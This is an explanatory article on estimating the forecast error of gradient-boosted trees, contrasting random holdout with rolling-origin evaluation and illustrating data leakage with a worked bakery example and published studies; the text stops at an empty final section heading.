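# Rolling-Origin Evaluation and Random Holdout for Time-Series Forecasts with Gradient-Boosted Trees

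## Forecasting as a table of rows, and the error to be estimated

A time series is a list of values of one quantity in time order, such as a shop's daily sales, a city's hourly electricity demand, or a river's weekly level. Forecasting means predicting future values from past ones and from anything else known in advance, such as the calendar. Statisticians developed methods specifically for time series, including exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones the most weight. Many forecasters now use general-purpose machine learning instead, very often gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees.

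People who rely on a forecast also need to know how far off it is likely to be. Forecasters can't measure this in advance, so they estimate it from past data by hiding some of the data, fitting the model to the rest, and averaging its errors on the hidden part. There are two main ways to choose what to hide. A random holdout takes rows at random from the whole period. Rolling-origin evaluation fits the model to data up to a cut-off date, tests it on what follows, then moves the cut-off forward and repeats. The two methods can give quite different error estimates for the same model, and the explanation starts with how forecasters turn a series into a table that a tree can use.

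### From a series to a table

A hypothetical bakery sold 20, 22, 21, 24, 30, 35, 28, 21, 23 and 22 loaves on ten successive days, starting on a Monday. A tree model needs a table in which every row holds some inputs (features) and one value to predict (the target). In the table below, each row belongs to one forecast origin, the last date whose data the forecast may use. Two columns are lag features, which hold earlier values of the series, and one is a calendar feature. The horizon, h, is the number of days from the origin to the target date.

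| Origin | Weekday of origin | Sales at origin | Sales one day before | Target, h = 1 | Target, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Tue | 22 | 20 | 21 | 30 |
| Day 3 | Wed | 21 | 22 | 24 | 35 |
| Day 4 | Thu | 24 | 21 | 30 | 28 |
| Day 5 | Fri | 30 | 24 | 35 | 21 |
| Day 6 | Sat | 35 | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Day 7 | Sun | 28 | 35 | 21 | 22 |
| Day 8 | Mon | 21 | 28 | 23 | not yet known |
| Day 9 | Tue | 23 | 21 | 22 | not yet known |
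| Day 10 | Wed | 22 | 23 | to forecast | to forecast |

Increasing the horizon from one day to three shifts the target column up by two rows and leaves the features in place. It also removes two training rows, because their target sales are in the future. With n values, p lag features and horizon h, the table has n − p − h + 1 complete rows, which here means eight for h = 1 and six for h = 3. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) call such a table the embedded matrix in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*.

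When a model forecasts h days ahead, the newest value it can use is always h days older than the target date. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, therefore give their boosted trees no sales lags shorter than h days. A more recent value would be leakage, information that the model will not have when it forecasts for real. The alternative to this direct approach is recursive forecasting, which forecasts one day ahead, puts the forecast into the lag column as if it were a sale, and repeats until it reaches the horizon.

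The same number appears in several rows. Friday's 30 loaves are the target for day 4, the newest sale for day 5 and the older sale for day 6. Neighbouring rows therefore share data, unlike rows that describe unrelated hospital patients.

### Autocorrelation, stationarity and drift

Lag features help only if past values carry information about later ones. Autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by some number of steps, measures this. For the bakery it is about 0.52 at a shift of one day, so a day of high sales tends to follow another. At a shift of three days it is about −0.45, because a quiet weekday comes three days after the weekend peak. Both figures are rough because they come from ten values, but they show why the one-day and three-day forecasts are different problems even with identical features.

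A series is stationary when its statistical behaviour does not depend on the date. Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity* sets out the everyday version, which requires a constant mean, a constant variance, and an autocovariance (the unscaled form of autocorrelation) that does not depend on time. The temperature in a deep cellar might qualify, if it varies around 12 degrees by the same amount throughout every year. Strictly speaking, the bakery's sales do not qualify, because Saturdays have a higher mean than Tuesdays. This does little harm, because the pattern repeats every week and a weekday column can describe it.

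Drift is a change in the process that generates the series. Suppose an office next to the bakery closes and sales fall by ten loaves on every weekday from then on. The rows from before the closure then reflect a relation between features and target that no longer holds, and the change could not have been predicted from the calendar columns. Drift can also be slow, as when a neighbourhood ages. A series may be non-stationary without drift. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a fresh random shock. This rule never changes, but the values can move arbitrarily far from where they started.

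### How boosted trees predict

A decision tree sorts rows by a few yes-or-no tests on single features and assigns one constant to all the rows that end up in the same group, called a leaf. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) gives an example from electricity demand, where the forecast is 6 gigawatts above 30°C at 10 in the morning on a Wednesday. Gradient boosting adds such trees one after another. Here is how it works on the bakery's eight complete rows for h = 1.

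1. Start with a constant, the mean of the eight targets, which is 25.5 loaves. The squared errors of this forecast add up to 178.
2. Subtract 25.5 from each target and fit a tree to what remains. With a single split allowed, the algorithm tries every threshold on every column and keeps the one that leaves the smallest squared error. Here the test is whether sales at the origin exceeded 29. The tree adds 6 to the two rows above that threshold and subtracts 2 from the other six. The squared errors now total 82.
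3. Fit a second tree to the errors still left. The best split now separates weekends from weekdays: subtract 3 if the origin is a Saturday or Sunday, add 1 otherwise. The total drops to 58.

For day 11 the origin is a Wednesday with 22 loaves, so the forecast is 25.5 − 2 + 1 = 24.5. In general, as in the recursion that *Boosted Embeddings for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) takes from the statistician Jerome Friedman,

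$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \rho_m\,\psi_m(x),$$

where $F_{m-1}$ is the model so far, $\psi_m$ is the new tree and $\rho_m$ is the size of the step. The bakery example takes full steps. Real models take much smaller ones and many more of them; Iyer and Dabbeeru use between 500 and 1,000 rounds.

Because each leaf holds a constant, the forecasts stay close to the range of the training targets. If a festival pushed Friday's sales to 90 loaves, that row would land in the same leaf as a Friday with 30, and the forecast for Saturday would still be 32.5. Hewamalage and colleagues show the same weakness on a steadily rising series, where machine-learning models with lag features and no other preprocessing largely fail to follow the series above its training range. The usual fix is to predict the change since the last value instead of the value itself.

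The other property is that the procedure does not use the order of the rows, so shuffling the eight rows produces the same two trees. Any information about time has to be in the columns, and *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) points out that the algorithm handles a lag column like any other input. A forecaster can therefore reuse a tool made for ordinary tables, but the software gives no warning when somebody draws a test set at random from a time series.

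### Why forecasters use them: the M5 competition

The best-known evidence for boosted trees in forecasting comes from the M5 competition of 2020, described in *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020). Walmart supplied more than five years of daily unit sales for 3,049 products in ten stores. Adding totals by store, state and category made 42,840 series, which 5,507 teams forecast 28 days ahead. The winner, YeonJun Im, averaged direct and recursive models built with LightGBM, a fast implementation of boosted trees. His error was 22.4% lower than that of the best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks, a form of exponential smoothing. Four of the five prize-winning entries used LightGBM, and the other used neural networks.

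Only 17 of the top 50 teams described their methods. The top 50 beat the benchmark by 40% on average for Walmart's overall sales but by only about 3% for individual products. Boosted trees also don't guarantee a good forecast. More than half of all teams did worse than a forecast that repeats the last observed value.

Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting with trees*, attribute the success largely to robustness. The software handles missing values and categories, needs no rescaling of inputs, and offers loss functions suited to sales with many zeros. It also works tolerably with its default settings, so contestants could spend their time on features. Newer methods have not displaced it. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's comparison on nine retail data sets, tuned LightGBM was close in accuracy to a tuned neural "world model", which carries a learned state for each item forward under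 the planned prices and promotions. The simple average of the two had the lowest error in 22 of 27 cases. LightGBM was clearly more accurate than the neural model on fast sellers and heavily promoted lines, but much less accurate on items absent from its training data.

### The error to be estimated

Let T be the last date with data, $\hat f_T$ the model fitted to everything up to T, and $x_t$ the row of features at origin t. Suppose the forecaster will use the model at M successive origins, starting now. The future error is

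$$E_{\text{future}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} \ell\big(y_{T+j+h},\ \hat f_T(x_{T+j})\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss, for example the absolute difference between sale and forecast. Every $y$ in this sum lies after T, so nobody can compute it today. What a forecaster can compute is a test error, on N origins from the past:

$$E_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{test}} \ell\big(y_{s+h},\ \hat f_{-}(x_s)\big),$$

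with $\hat f_{-}$ fitted only to the rows left over for training.

The formulas differ in the dates and in the model. The test dates are in the past, so if the office next to the bakery closed last month, a test spread over three years mostly measures errors under conditions that no longer hold. The tested model $\hat f_{-}$ has learned from fewer rows than the model the bakery will use, which usually makes it somewhat worse, and if the missing rows are the most recent ones, it is also out of date. These two differences can bias the estimate in opposite directions, so a test error that matches the future error doesn't prove that the method is sound.

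The error on the training rows is a much worse guide. The bakery's sum of squared errors fell from 178 to 82 to 58, and more trees could reduce it to zero without improving the forecast for day 11.

Even for data without a time order, the error to be estimated can be defined in two ways. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the one model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of models fitted to many data sets of the same size from the same source. They prove that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation (testing on each part of the data in turn) estimates the average better than it estimates the error of the model at hand. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. A forecaster wants the error of one particular model, and time-series data may violate either assumption.

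### Measuring it

Suppose four more days pass at the bakery, and the two-tree model above forecasts each one a day ahead. The persistence forecast repeats the last observed value, and the last column repeats the value from the same weekday a week earlier.

| Day | Sold | Two-tree model | Persistence | Same weekday last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thu | 26 | 24.5 | 22 | 24 |
| Fri | 31 | 24.5 | 26 | 30 |
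| Sat | 36 | 32.5 | 31 | 35 |
| Sun | 27 | 28.5 | 36 | 28 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of their average square:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{|e_1|+\dots+|e_N|}{N}, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{e_1^2+\dots+e_N^2}{N}},$$

where $e_i$ is the sale minus the forecast on test day i.

The model's MAE is 3.25 loaves. Its RMSE is higher, at 3.84, because squaring gives extra weight to Friday's miss of 6.5 loaves. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, while forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error. A product that sells on one day in three has median daily sales of zero, so a forecaster judged by MAE would do best by always predicting no sales. Makridakis and colleagues chose squared errors for M5 for this reason.

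An error of 3.25 loaves means little until one knows how hard the series is to predict. Skill relative to persistence supplies the comparison:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{MAE of the model}}{\text{MAE of persistence}}.$$

Persistence has an MAE of 5.75 here, so the model's skill is 0.43, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than repeating the last value. Using last week's sales as the forecast (the last column) gives an MAE of 1.25, much lower than the boosted model's. Because a model can beat persistence and still do worse than a seasonal forecast, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend comparing models of seasonal series with a seasonal baseline. On a random walk, persistence is the best possible forecast, so any apparent skill is luck.

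To compare series of different sizes, the M5 organisers divided the squared error by that of persistence over the training period:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{(e_{n+1}^2+\dots+e_{n+h}^2)\,/\,h}{(\Delta_2^2+\dots+\Delta_n^2)\,/\,(n-1)}}.$$

Here n is the number of training days, h is the forecast horizon, 28 days, $e_t$ is the model's error on day t, and $\Delta_t$ is the change in sales from day t − 1 to day t, which is the error of persistence. The denominator uses one-day-ahead errors, so a value above 1 at a longer horizon does not by itself mean that persistence would have done better.

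### Estimating one error, ranking many

Forecasters use test errors to estimate how many loaves the bakery's forecast will typically miss by, and to pick the best of several candidate models. A method for estimating error can do one of these well and the other badly. Suppose four models have future errors of 10, 11, 12 and 13 loaves. A method that gives estimates of 7, 8, 9 and 10 is three loaves too optimistic for every model but ranks them correctly. Estimates of 10.6, 10.4, 12.6 and 12.4 are all within 0.6 loaves of the future errors, but they would lead the forecaster to pick the second model instead of the first.

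*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) compared ten estimation methods on 3,111 series. Each method chose among 50 models using the first 70% of a series, and the choice was then checked on the remaining 30%. No method found the best model more than about one time in ten, though a random guess would find it only one time in fifty. Even so, the chosen model's error was typically only 0.28% above that of the best model under the best methods, and 0.58% above it under a single chronological split. Random K-fold cross-validation, in which each row appears once in a randomly drawn test set, had been the worst method at estimating the size of the error in an earlier study of 174 series. In the 2021 comparison, however, the models it chose had a typical gap of 0.32%, close to that of the best methods. On series with fewer than 1,000 values, the gap was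 larger for every method, between roughly 1.2% and 2.3%.

The explanation is probably that an error common to all candidates cancels when they are compared. Bates and colleagues cite work showing that comparing two models is, in a sense, statistically easier than estimating the error of either. But the bias cancels only if it is about the same for every model. The 3,111-series experiment compared eleven kinds of learner, only one of which was gradient boosting, and all forecast a single step ahead. If a flawed test underestimates the error of a model with a thousand deep trees more than that of a model with fifty shallow trees, the ranking can be wrong as well as the estimates.

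## How a random holdout misjudges boosted trees on a time series

Random holdout is the usual test for ordinary tabular data, and forecasters often use it because it is their software's default. Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* that most libraries for automated model search use random cross-validation unless the user changes the setting.

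1. Build the table of features and targets from the whole series.
2. Draw some of the rows at random, often a fifth, and set them aside as the test set.
3. Fit the trees to the remaining rows.
4. Predict the targets of the test rows and average the losses.

Random K-fold cross-validation repeats steps 2 to 4 K times, once for each fold.

The bakery's table has eight complete rows for a one-day horizon. Suppose the random holdout selects the rows with origins on day 5, a Friday, and day 8, a Monday, for testing. The target in the Friday row is Saturday's sales, 35 loaves. A forecaster at closing time that Friday would have had three complete rows to learn from, but the model trains on the other six rows, three of which have origins after that Friday. Saturday's 35 loaves also appear twice among the training inputs, as the newest sale in the row for day 6 and the older sale in the row for day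 7.

A tree predicts each row's target from that row's features alone, so it cannot look up a test row's missing target in the inputs of another row, even if the value appears there. A random holdout misleads when some column lets the trees find the training rows closest in time to the test row, and the targets of those rows resemble the test target. A date or row number is enough, as are year, month and day together, and a slow-moving feature such as a 30-day average can do nearly as well. If a random fifth of a long table is held out, about 96% of test rows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, and 64% have both.

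### Neighbouring dates

Take a random walk whose daily shocks have mean 0 and variance 1, and give the trees the date as their only feature. Suppose day t is in the test set and the days on either side of it are in the training set. A leaf that holds those two days predicts their average, and its error is

$$y_t - \tfrac{1}{2}(y_{t-1}+y_{t+1}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t+1}),$$

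where $\varepsilon_t$ is the shock on day t. The variance of this error is ¼ (1 + 1) = ½, so the RMSE is 0.71.

When the same model forecasts the next 30 days, every future date falls into the leaf with the latest training dates, so the best the trees can do is repeat the last value. After h days, h shocks have accumulated, so the error variance is h. Its average over the 30 days is 15.5, so the RMSE is 3.94, more than five times the holdout RMSE.

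Much of this difference comes from the horizon, since the RMSE is 1 for a forecaster who needs only tomorrow's value. But 0.71 is too low even for that forecaster, because it implies a skill of 0.29 on a series where no forecast can beat persistence. The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that both neighbours of each test day are in the training set. Without that assumption, the error variance rises from 0.50 to about 0.63 when a fifth of the days are held out.

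Neighbouring records are more alike when measurements are taken closer together. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) used about 3.9 million records, one per second, from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker to predict the ship's fuel flow from conditions at the same moment, such as its speed. With a random fifth of the records as the test set, XGBoost had an RMSE of 23 litres per hour and an R² of 0.98. (R² is the share of the variance in the test targets that the model explains. A constant forecast at their mean scores 0, and a worse forecast scores below 0.) With the last fifth as the test set, XGBoost's RMSE was 169 and its R² was −0.10. Ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients, had an RMSE of 77 on the random test set and 65 on the last fifth, so the random split favoured XGBoost even though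 ridge regression was much more accurate on later data.

This was not a forecasting task, and operating conditions may also have changed in the last fifth of the record, so neighbouring rows probably don't explain the whole collapse. They do explain why the flexible model gained so much from the random split. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) isolated the effect of near-copies on ordinary tables by putting duplicates of test rows into the training set. The duplicates inflated test scores more for models with more capacity to memorise single rows. At a duplication rate of 10%, the average inflation, divided by its standard deviation across data sets, was 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.78 for XGBoost and 1.11 for an unconstrained decision tree.

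Repeating the random draw does not reveal the misjudgment. Chittamuru and colleagues repeated theirs ten times, and every model's RMSE had a standard deviation below 0.08 litres per hour. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, make the general point that repetition reduces the variation due to the draw but cannot fix a split that tests the wrong task.

### Values beyond the training range

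A random holdout can also misjudge boosted trees without leaking any particular number, because the trees give flat forecasts beyond their training range. On a series that rises by 1 a day, a model that keeps predicting the last training value is wrong by 1 on the first future day, 2 on the second and 20 on the twentieth. Its mean absolute error over those 20 days is 10.5.

A random holdout almost never tests forecasts beyond the end of the training data. Nearly every test day lies between training days, with a lower value before it and a higher one after it, and the average of those two neighbours is exactly right. Even a much cruder tree, whose leaves each cover ten consecutive days, would have a mean absolute error of only about 2.8 on random test days. Its error over the next 20 days would average 15, because its last leaf predicts the mean of the final ten days.

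Predicting the daily change instead works perfectly in this example, because the change is always 1. Trends can also enter through the features. *RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used gradient boosting to forecast next-day rain in Bangladesh, with the year among the inputs. All the test years came after the training years, so the trees applied any rule they had learned about the last training years to every later year. Removing the year and the station code raised the model's skill over the long-term average from 0.074 to 0.091. A random split would hide this damage, because every test year would also occur in training.

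*Longitudinal Trends in Noncommunicable Disease Risk Factors and Premature Mortality* uses 22 annual values for Saudi Arabia, from 2000 to 2021. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each year on a model fitted to all the others, gave gradient boosting an RMSE of 0.31 percentage points and an R² of 0.98. In tests that kept the years in order, the RMSE was 1.17 and the R² was −2.5. The trees' inability to extrapolate can't be the only reason, since the RMSE of ordinary linear regression, which does extrapolate, rose from 0.55 to 8.27. With 22 rows and ten correlated features, a model trained only on the early years has very little data to learn from.

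### Overlapping targets

Many forecasters need a total over several days. If the bakery orders flour once a week, its target is the sum of the next seven days' sales. At the end of day 2 that sum is 182 loaves, and at the end of day 3 it is 183. The two windows share six of their seven days, so the second sum is the first minus the 21 loaves of day 3 plus the 22 loaves of day 10.

This overlap can create apparent skill from nothing. Suppose daily sales are independent random numbers with variance σ², so that nobody can forecast them. The weekly sum has variance 7σ², and a forecaster who always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. In a random holdout, a leaf that averages the targets of the rows just before and just after the test row makes the error

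$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(y_t - y_{t+1} - y_{t+7} + y_{t+8}),$$

because all the other days cancel. Its variance is σ², so the R² is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, on a series of pure noise. Daily targets from the same series would give the trees no such help.

A chronological split has the same fault only at its border, where the last six training rows have targets that reach into the test period. Forecasters remove those rows to leave a gap. *Multi-source temporal fusion and multi-station learning for early warning*, a study of crop pests, left a four-week gap between training and test data, equal to its longest horizon. Under a random split, nearly every test row has training rows like these on both sides, and removing them all would leave little to train on.

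### A shock shared by many series

Retailers usually fit one model to the sales of many shops or products together. Suppose the bakery belongs to a chain of 100 shops, and a festival adds 20 loaves to each shop's sales on one Saturday. A random holdout of a fifth of the rows leaves about 80 shops' results for that Saturday in the training set. If the date is a feature, a tree can isolate the Saturday, learn the increase from those shops and predict it correctly for the other 20 shops. A forecast made on the Friday before could not use those rows, because they would not exist yet. Hewamalage and colleagues give COVID-19 as an example of a shock that carries information from one series into the future of another.

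Alve and colleagues measured this leak on 618,650 daily records from 35 weather stations in Bangladesh. Rain tends to fall at many stations at once, and the median correlation between two stations for whether it rained on a given day was 0.51. The models' only inputs were the station code, year, month and day. The random test held out a fifth of the rows. In the chronological test, the models trained on data up to 1999 and forecast 2005 to 2014. The score was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen wet day above a randomly chosen dry one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

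A random forest, which averages many separately grown trees, had an AUC of 0.889 in the random test, higher than any model in the chronological test, even with recent rainfall as an input. On the later years it scored 0.835, below the 0.859 of climatology, which forecasts how often it has rained at that station at that time of year. Gradient boosting's AUC fell less, from 0.867 to 0.849, but its R² for the amount of rain was 0.16 in the random test and 0.08 in the chronological test. To check the explanation, Alve and colleagues gave the model the average rainfall at all the other stations on the day to be forecast, which no forecaster could know. Its AUC on the later years rose to 0.921. So same-day rainfall at other stations was valuable information, and the random split had let the trees recover a small part of it from the calendar.

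With rainfall over the previous days added to the inputs, gradient boosting scored 0.885 in the random test and 0.879 in the chronological one. Alve and colleagues say the scores are close because these features don't let a model look up the target day. The trees also had more useful inputs to split on than the date. Rainfall at the other stations on the day of the forecast, one day before the target, is a legitimate input, and adding it raised the skill over climatology from 0.091 to 0.131.

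Using one cut-off date for all series prevents this leak, but giving each shop its own cut-off date allows it again, even though each shop's rows stay in time order.

### Features computed before the split

Some leaks happen in step 1 of the procedure, before anyone has drawn a test set. Suppose the bakery's analyst adds a three-day rolling mean centred on the origin. For the Friday row, it covers Thursday, Friday and Saturday, so it equals (24 + 30 + 35) / 3 = 29.67. The table also holds the Thursday and Friday values, and subtracting them from three times the mean gives 35, which is the target. The trees would need many splits to approximate this subtraction, but they would get close. The bakery could never compute this feature for a real forecast.

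A chronological split doesn't prevent this leak, because the rolling mean in each test row includes the value to be predicted. Ending the rolling mean at the forecast origin fixes it. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that smoothing and decomposition (separating a series into components such as trend and season) cause the same problem when forecasters apply them to the whole series before splitting it.

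Scaling the data before the split is the best-known type of leakage and one of the least harmful. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* found that it raised the AUC by less than 0.005 on samples of 50 rows and by almost nothing on samples of 200 or more. Trees benefit even less than other models, because rescaling a feature keeps its values in the same order and leaves the same splits available. However, these experiments used ordinary classification tables. In a time series with a strong trend, dividing the target by the maximum of the whole series leaks how high future values will go.

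Target encoding, which replaces a category such as a shop's name with the average target for that category, is more dangerous. When the average included the test rows, the AUC rose by 0.021 on average across 1,208 data sets with categorical features. For a time series, an average over all dates also carries later changes back into earlier rows. If a branch lost half its customers last month, its encoded value reflects that loss even in rows from three years ago. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) describes a safe version for predicting how long computing jobs will run. Each user's average covers only the training jobs they submitted before the job in question, and a user with no history gets the median of all training jobs.

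Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested the effect of building input rows before splitting the data. They used LSTMs, neural networks that read a sequence step by step, rather than trees, on 1,462 daily mean temperatures from 2013 to 2017. In the leaky version, they cut the whole series into windows of past values with their targets, then divided the windows between training and test sets, so windows near a border contained days from both sides. In the clean version, they divided the series first and built windows inside each part.

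They did this for a two-way split in time order (80% training, 20% test), a three-way split in time order with a validation set, and ten-fold cross-validation. They ran each configuration ten times. The table shows how much lower the leaky version's RMSE was than the clean version's, as a percentage.

| Window (days) | Lag step | Two-way split | Three-way split | Ten-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 4.60 | 4.81 |
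| 7 | 1 | 2.27 | 2.75 | 7.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.16 | 1.93 | 3.68 |
| 10 | 2 | −2.46 | 1.64 | 19.29 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.56 | 4.97 | 20.51 |

Cross-validation has many more borders than a single split, so it makes sense that leakage affected it most. The two largest figures need some care. At a lag step of 2, the clean ten-fold runs had a mean RMSE of 2.09 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is larger than the 0.40 difference between the clean and leaky runs. The ten-fold results for 3-, 7- and 10-day windows show no consistent trend, although Albelali and Ahmed conclude that shorter windows leak more.

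The ten folds in this table were unbroken stretches of time, so the table doesn't measure the effect of a random draw. Some of the preliminary runs come closer to doing so. With 50 passes through the training data and windows built before the split, mean RMSE was 1.63 for a random 80/20 split and 1.78 for a sequential one. For ten-fold cross-validation, it was 1.67 with random folds and 1.85 with sequential ones. The random versions were therefore about 8% and 10% lower, for one series and one kind of network.

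### The gap for boosted trees

Boosted trees can do much worse than that. *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* reports both kinds of test for XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and three older methods on real forecasting tasks. The first task was to predict the blood glucose of six people with type 1 diabetes 30 minutes ahead. Readings came every five minutes, and the 113 features included the last six readings. Random K-fold cross-validation shuffled the rows. The test in time order used five successive folds and trained each fold's model only on earlier data.

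| Model | R², random folds | R², time order |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.957 | 0.720 |
| XGBoost | 0.944 | 0.686 |
| LightGBM | 0.938 | 0.710 |
| Random forest | 0.922 | 0.717 |
| Classical gradient boosting | 0.886 | 0.737 |
| AdaBoost | 0.796 | 0.678 |

If the test targets varied equally in both tests, XGBoost's drop would mean an RMSE about 2.4 times as high. XGBoost also fell from second in the random test to fifth in time order, while classical gradient boosting rose from fifth to first, so the bias did not cancel when the models were compared. A forecaster who used the random folds to set the number of trees would probably choose too many.

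The gap between random folds and time order was larger in the other two tasks. For fine-particle pollution at 12 Beijing stations, 24 hours ahead, most models had an R² between 0.33 and 0.89 with random folds, and all six had an R² below zero in time order. For the electricity use of ten buildings, one hour ahead, the ranges were 0.90 to 0.99 with random folds and 0.24 to 0.34 in time order.

These figures probably overstate the fault of the random split. The early folds of a test in time order train on only a small part of the data, which raises their errors. When the same study trained on the first 70% of the buildings' two-year record and tested on the rest, R² was between 0.59 and 0.76. Compared with that test, the random folds overestimated R² by around 0.3, less than half of the reported gap. R² also depends on how much the targets vary in the test period, so *Drift-Aware Digital-Twin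 Readiness for Two-Stage Reverse Osmosis* warns that the cause cannot be identified from such a gap alone. In that study, a random forest's R² for the water flow in a treatment plant fell from above 0.83 to 0.04 when tested in time order.

*TabReD* (2024) avoids unequal training data by comparing time-based and shuffled splits with training, validation and test sets of the same size, on tables such as delivery times and house prices. XGBoost's lead over neural networks was smaller on the time-based test sets than on the shuffled ones. The average score inflation can be modest in such tables. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* puts the effect of ignoring time at about 0.023 AUC across 14 data sets, after leaving out currency trading.

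Khan and colleagues found only a small gap between random and time-ordered tests on a true forecasting task. They predicted the hourly output of a solar plant in Porto one day ahead, mainly from weather forecasts, using Extra Trees, a relative of the random forest that draws its split thresholds at random. Shuffled ten-fold cross-validation gave an RMSE of 11.02% of the plant's capacity. Three time-ordered tests, including a rolling-origin evaluation with monthly retraining, gave between 11.61% and 11.69%, so the shuffled estimate was about 6% too low. The gap appeared mainly with the full set of 21 features, some of which neighbouring hours share, such as the previous day's output. With only six weather inputs, the RMSEs from all four tests were within 0.25 percentage points of each other.

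## When random or blocked cross-validation is sound

Random folds made the error estimate of Khan and colleagues only about 6% too low, and on some tables they do no harm. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that random K-fold cross-validation is valid if the model's errors are uncorrelated and the model is purely autoregressive, meaning its only features are earlier values of the series. The errors here are the differences between the targets and the forecasts the model would make after training on unlimited data, so they measure what the features leave unexplained rather than how well the trees fit.

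### Why reused values do no harm

The argument assumes a stationary series, squared-error loss and a horizon of one step. Write each target as

$$y_{t+1} = g(x_t) + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $x_t$ holds the last p values, g is the best forecast that those values allow, and ε is a shock whose mean is zero whatever happened before it. Now fit a model $\hat g$ without the row for origin t, and test it on that row. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, splits the squared error into three parts:

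$$\big(y_{t+1}-\hat g(x_t)\big)^2 = \varepsilon_{t+1}^2 + 2\,\varepsilon_{t+1}\big(g(x_t)-\hat g(x_t)\big) + \big(g(x_t)-\hat g(x_t)\big)^2.$$

1. The square of the shock averages σ², the variance of the shocks. It is the same for every model and every date, and no forecast can remove it.
2. The last part is the estimation error, which arises because $\hat g$ learned from limited data. In a stationary series it is about as large on a past row as on a future one, apart from the slightly smaller training set.
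3. The middle part averages zero if the shock in the test row has no influence on the forecast $\hat g(x_t)$. If so, the average test error equals σ² plus the estimation error, which is what a forecaster will incur on new dates.

With unrelated hospital patients, the middle part vanishes automatically. In a time series it might not, because the test target is also an input in the next p rows. In the bakery data, the Friday row's target is Saturday's 35 loaves. Suppose that is three more than g would forecast. The Saturday row has 35 as an input and Sunday's 28 as its target. The trees can learn from that row what tends to follow a day with 35 sales, but not that Friday's forecast should have been three loaves higher, because the only new shock in the row is Sunday's, which is unrelated to Saturday's.

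Lusompa objects that the middle part is not exactly zero in a finite sample, even with shocks like these. Suppose a series starts at 1, each later value is half the previous one plus a shock of +1 or −1, and there are three rows. If we fit a line through the origin to the last two rows and test it on the first, the squared shock contributes 1 to the expected squared error, the estimation error contributes 0.60, and the middle part contributes 0.013. The middle part is not zero because the first shock changes the inputs of the other two rows, and so changes how much weight each one gets in the fit. It is exactly zero only for the last row of a series, where the training rows all come earlier, as in a real forecast.

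Lusompa's algebra is correct, but the bias looks small. For linear autoregressions, the leading term of the bias is zero because the later of any two shocks has mean zero given everything before it. With n rows, the remaining bias shrinks roughly as 1/n², while the estimation error shrinks as 1/n. Lusompa's more practical worry is that the bias differs between candidate models and could change which one is selected. This is most likely to matter when the series is short and the candidates perform similarly.

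Bergmeir and colleagues backed the theory with simulations and a real example, where K-fold cross-validation compared favourably with both a single chronological split and a version of cross-validation that deletes the training rows near each test row.

### When the errors are correlated

The result fails if the model omits something that persists from one day to the next. Suppose a series has 100 days of data, and the correlation between two values is 0.9 for neighbouring days, 0.81 for days two apart, and so on. The model has no lag features, so it always predicts the mean of its training rows, and its errors are as autocorrelated as the series itself.

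Leave-one-out cross-validation gives an expected squared error of 0.84 times the variance of the series, while the true figure is 0.99 for the next day and 1.16 for a day one month ahead. The 0.84 is the sum of 1.00 for the error term, 0.17 for estimation and −0.33 for the middle term of the formula. The middle term is large and negative because the neighbours of a test day lie on the same side of the mean as the test day and pull the forecast towards that day's value. Adding yesterday's value as a feature leaves only the unpredictable shocks as errors, and the bias almost disappears.

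Including too few lags is therefore worse than including too many. A model with superfluous lags still contains the correct model as a special case, so its errors stay uncorrelated, and cross-validation captures the estimation error that the extra flexibility adds. *lassopack* (2019), which describes software for penalised regression, likewise concludes that K-fold cross-validation suits an overfitted autoregression that is not otherwise badly misspecified.

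Some summaries omit the condition on the errors. R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016), which announced an R function for this method, extends the method to any model whose predictors are lagged values of the target. But the function tests the residuals for autocorrelation, and its manual, *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model* by Caceres and Hyndman, warns that if the test is significant, the cross-validated error can be too low and should not be used.

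### Experiments on stationary series

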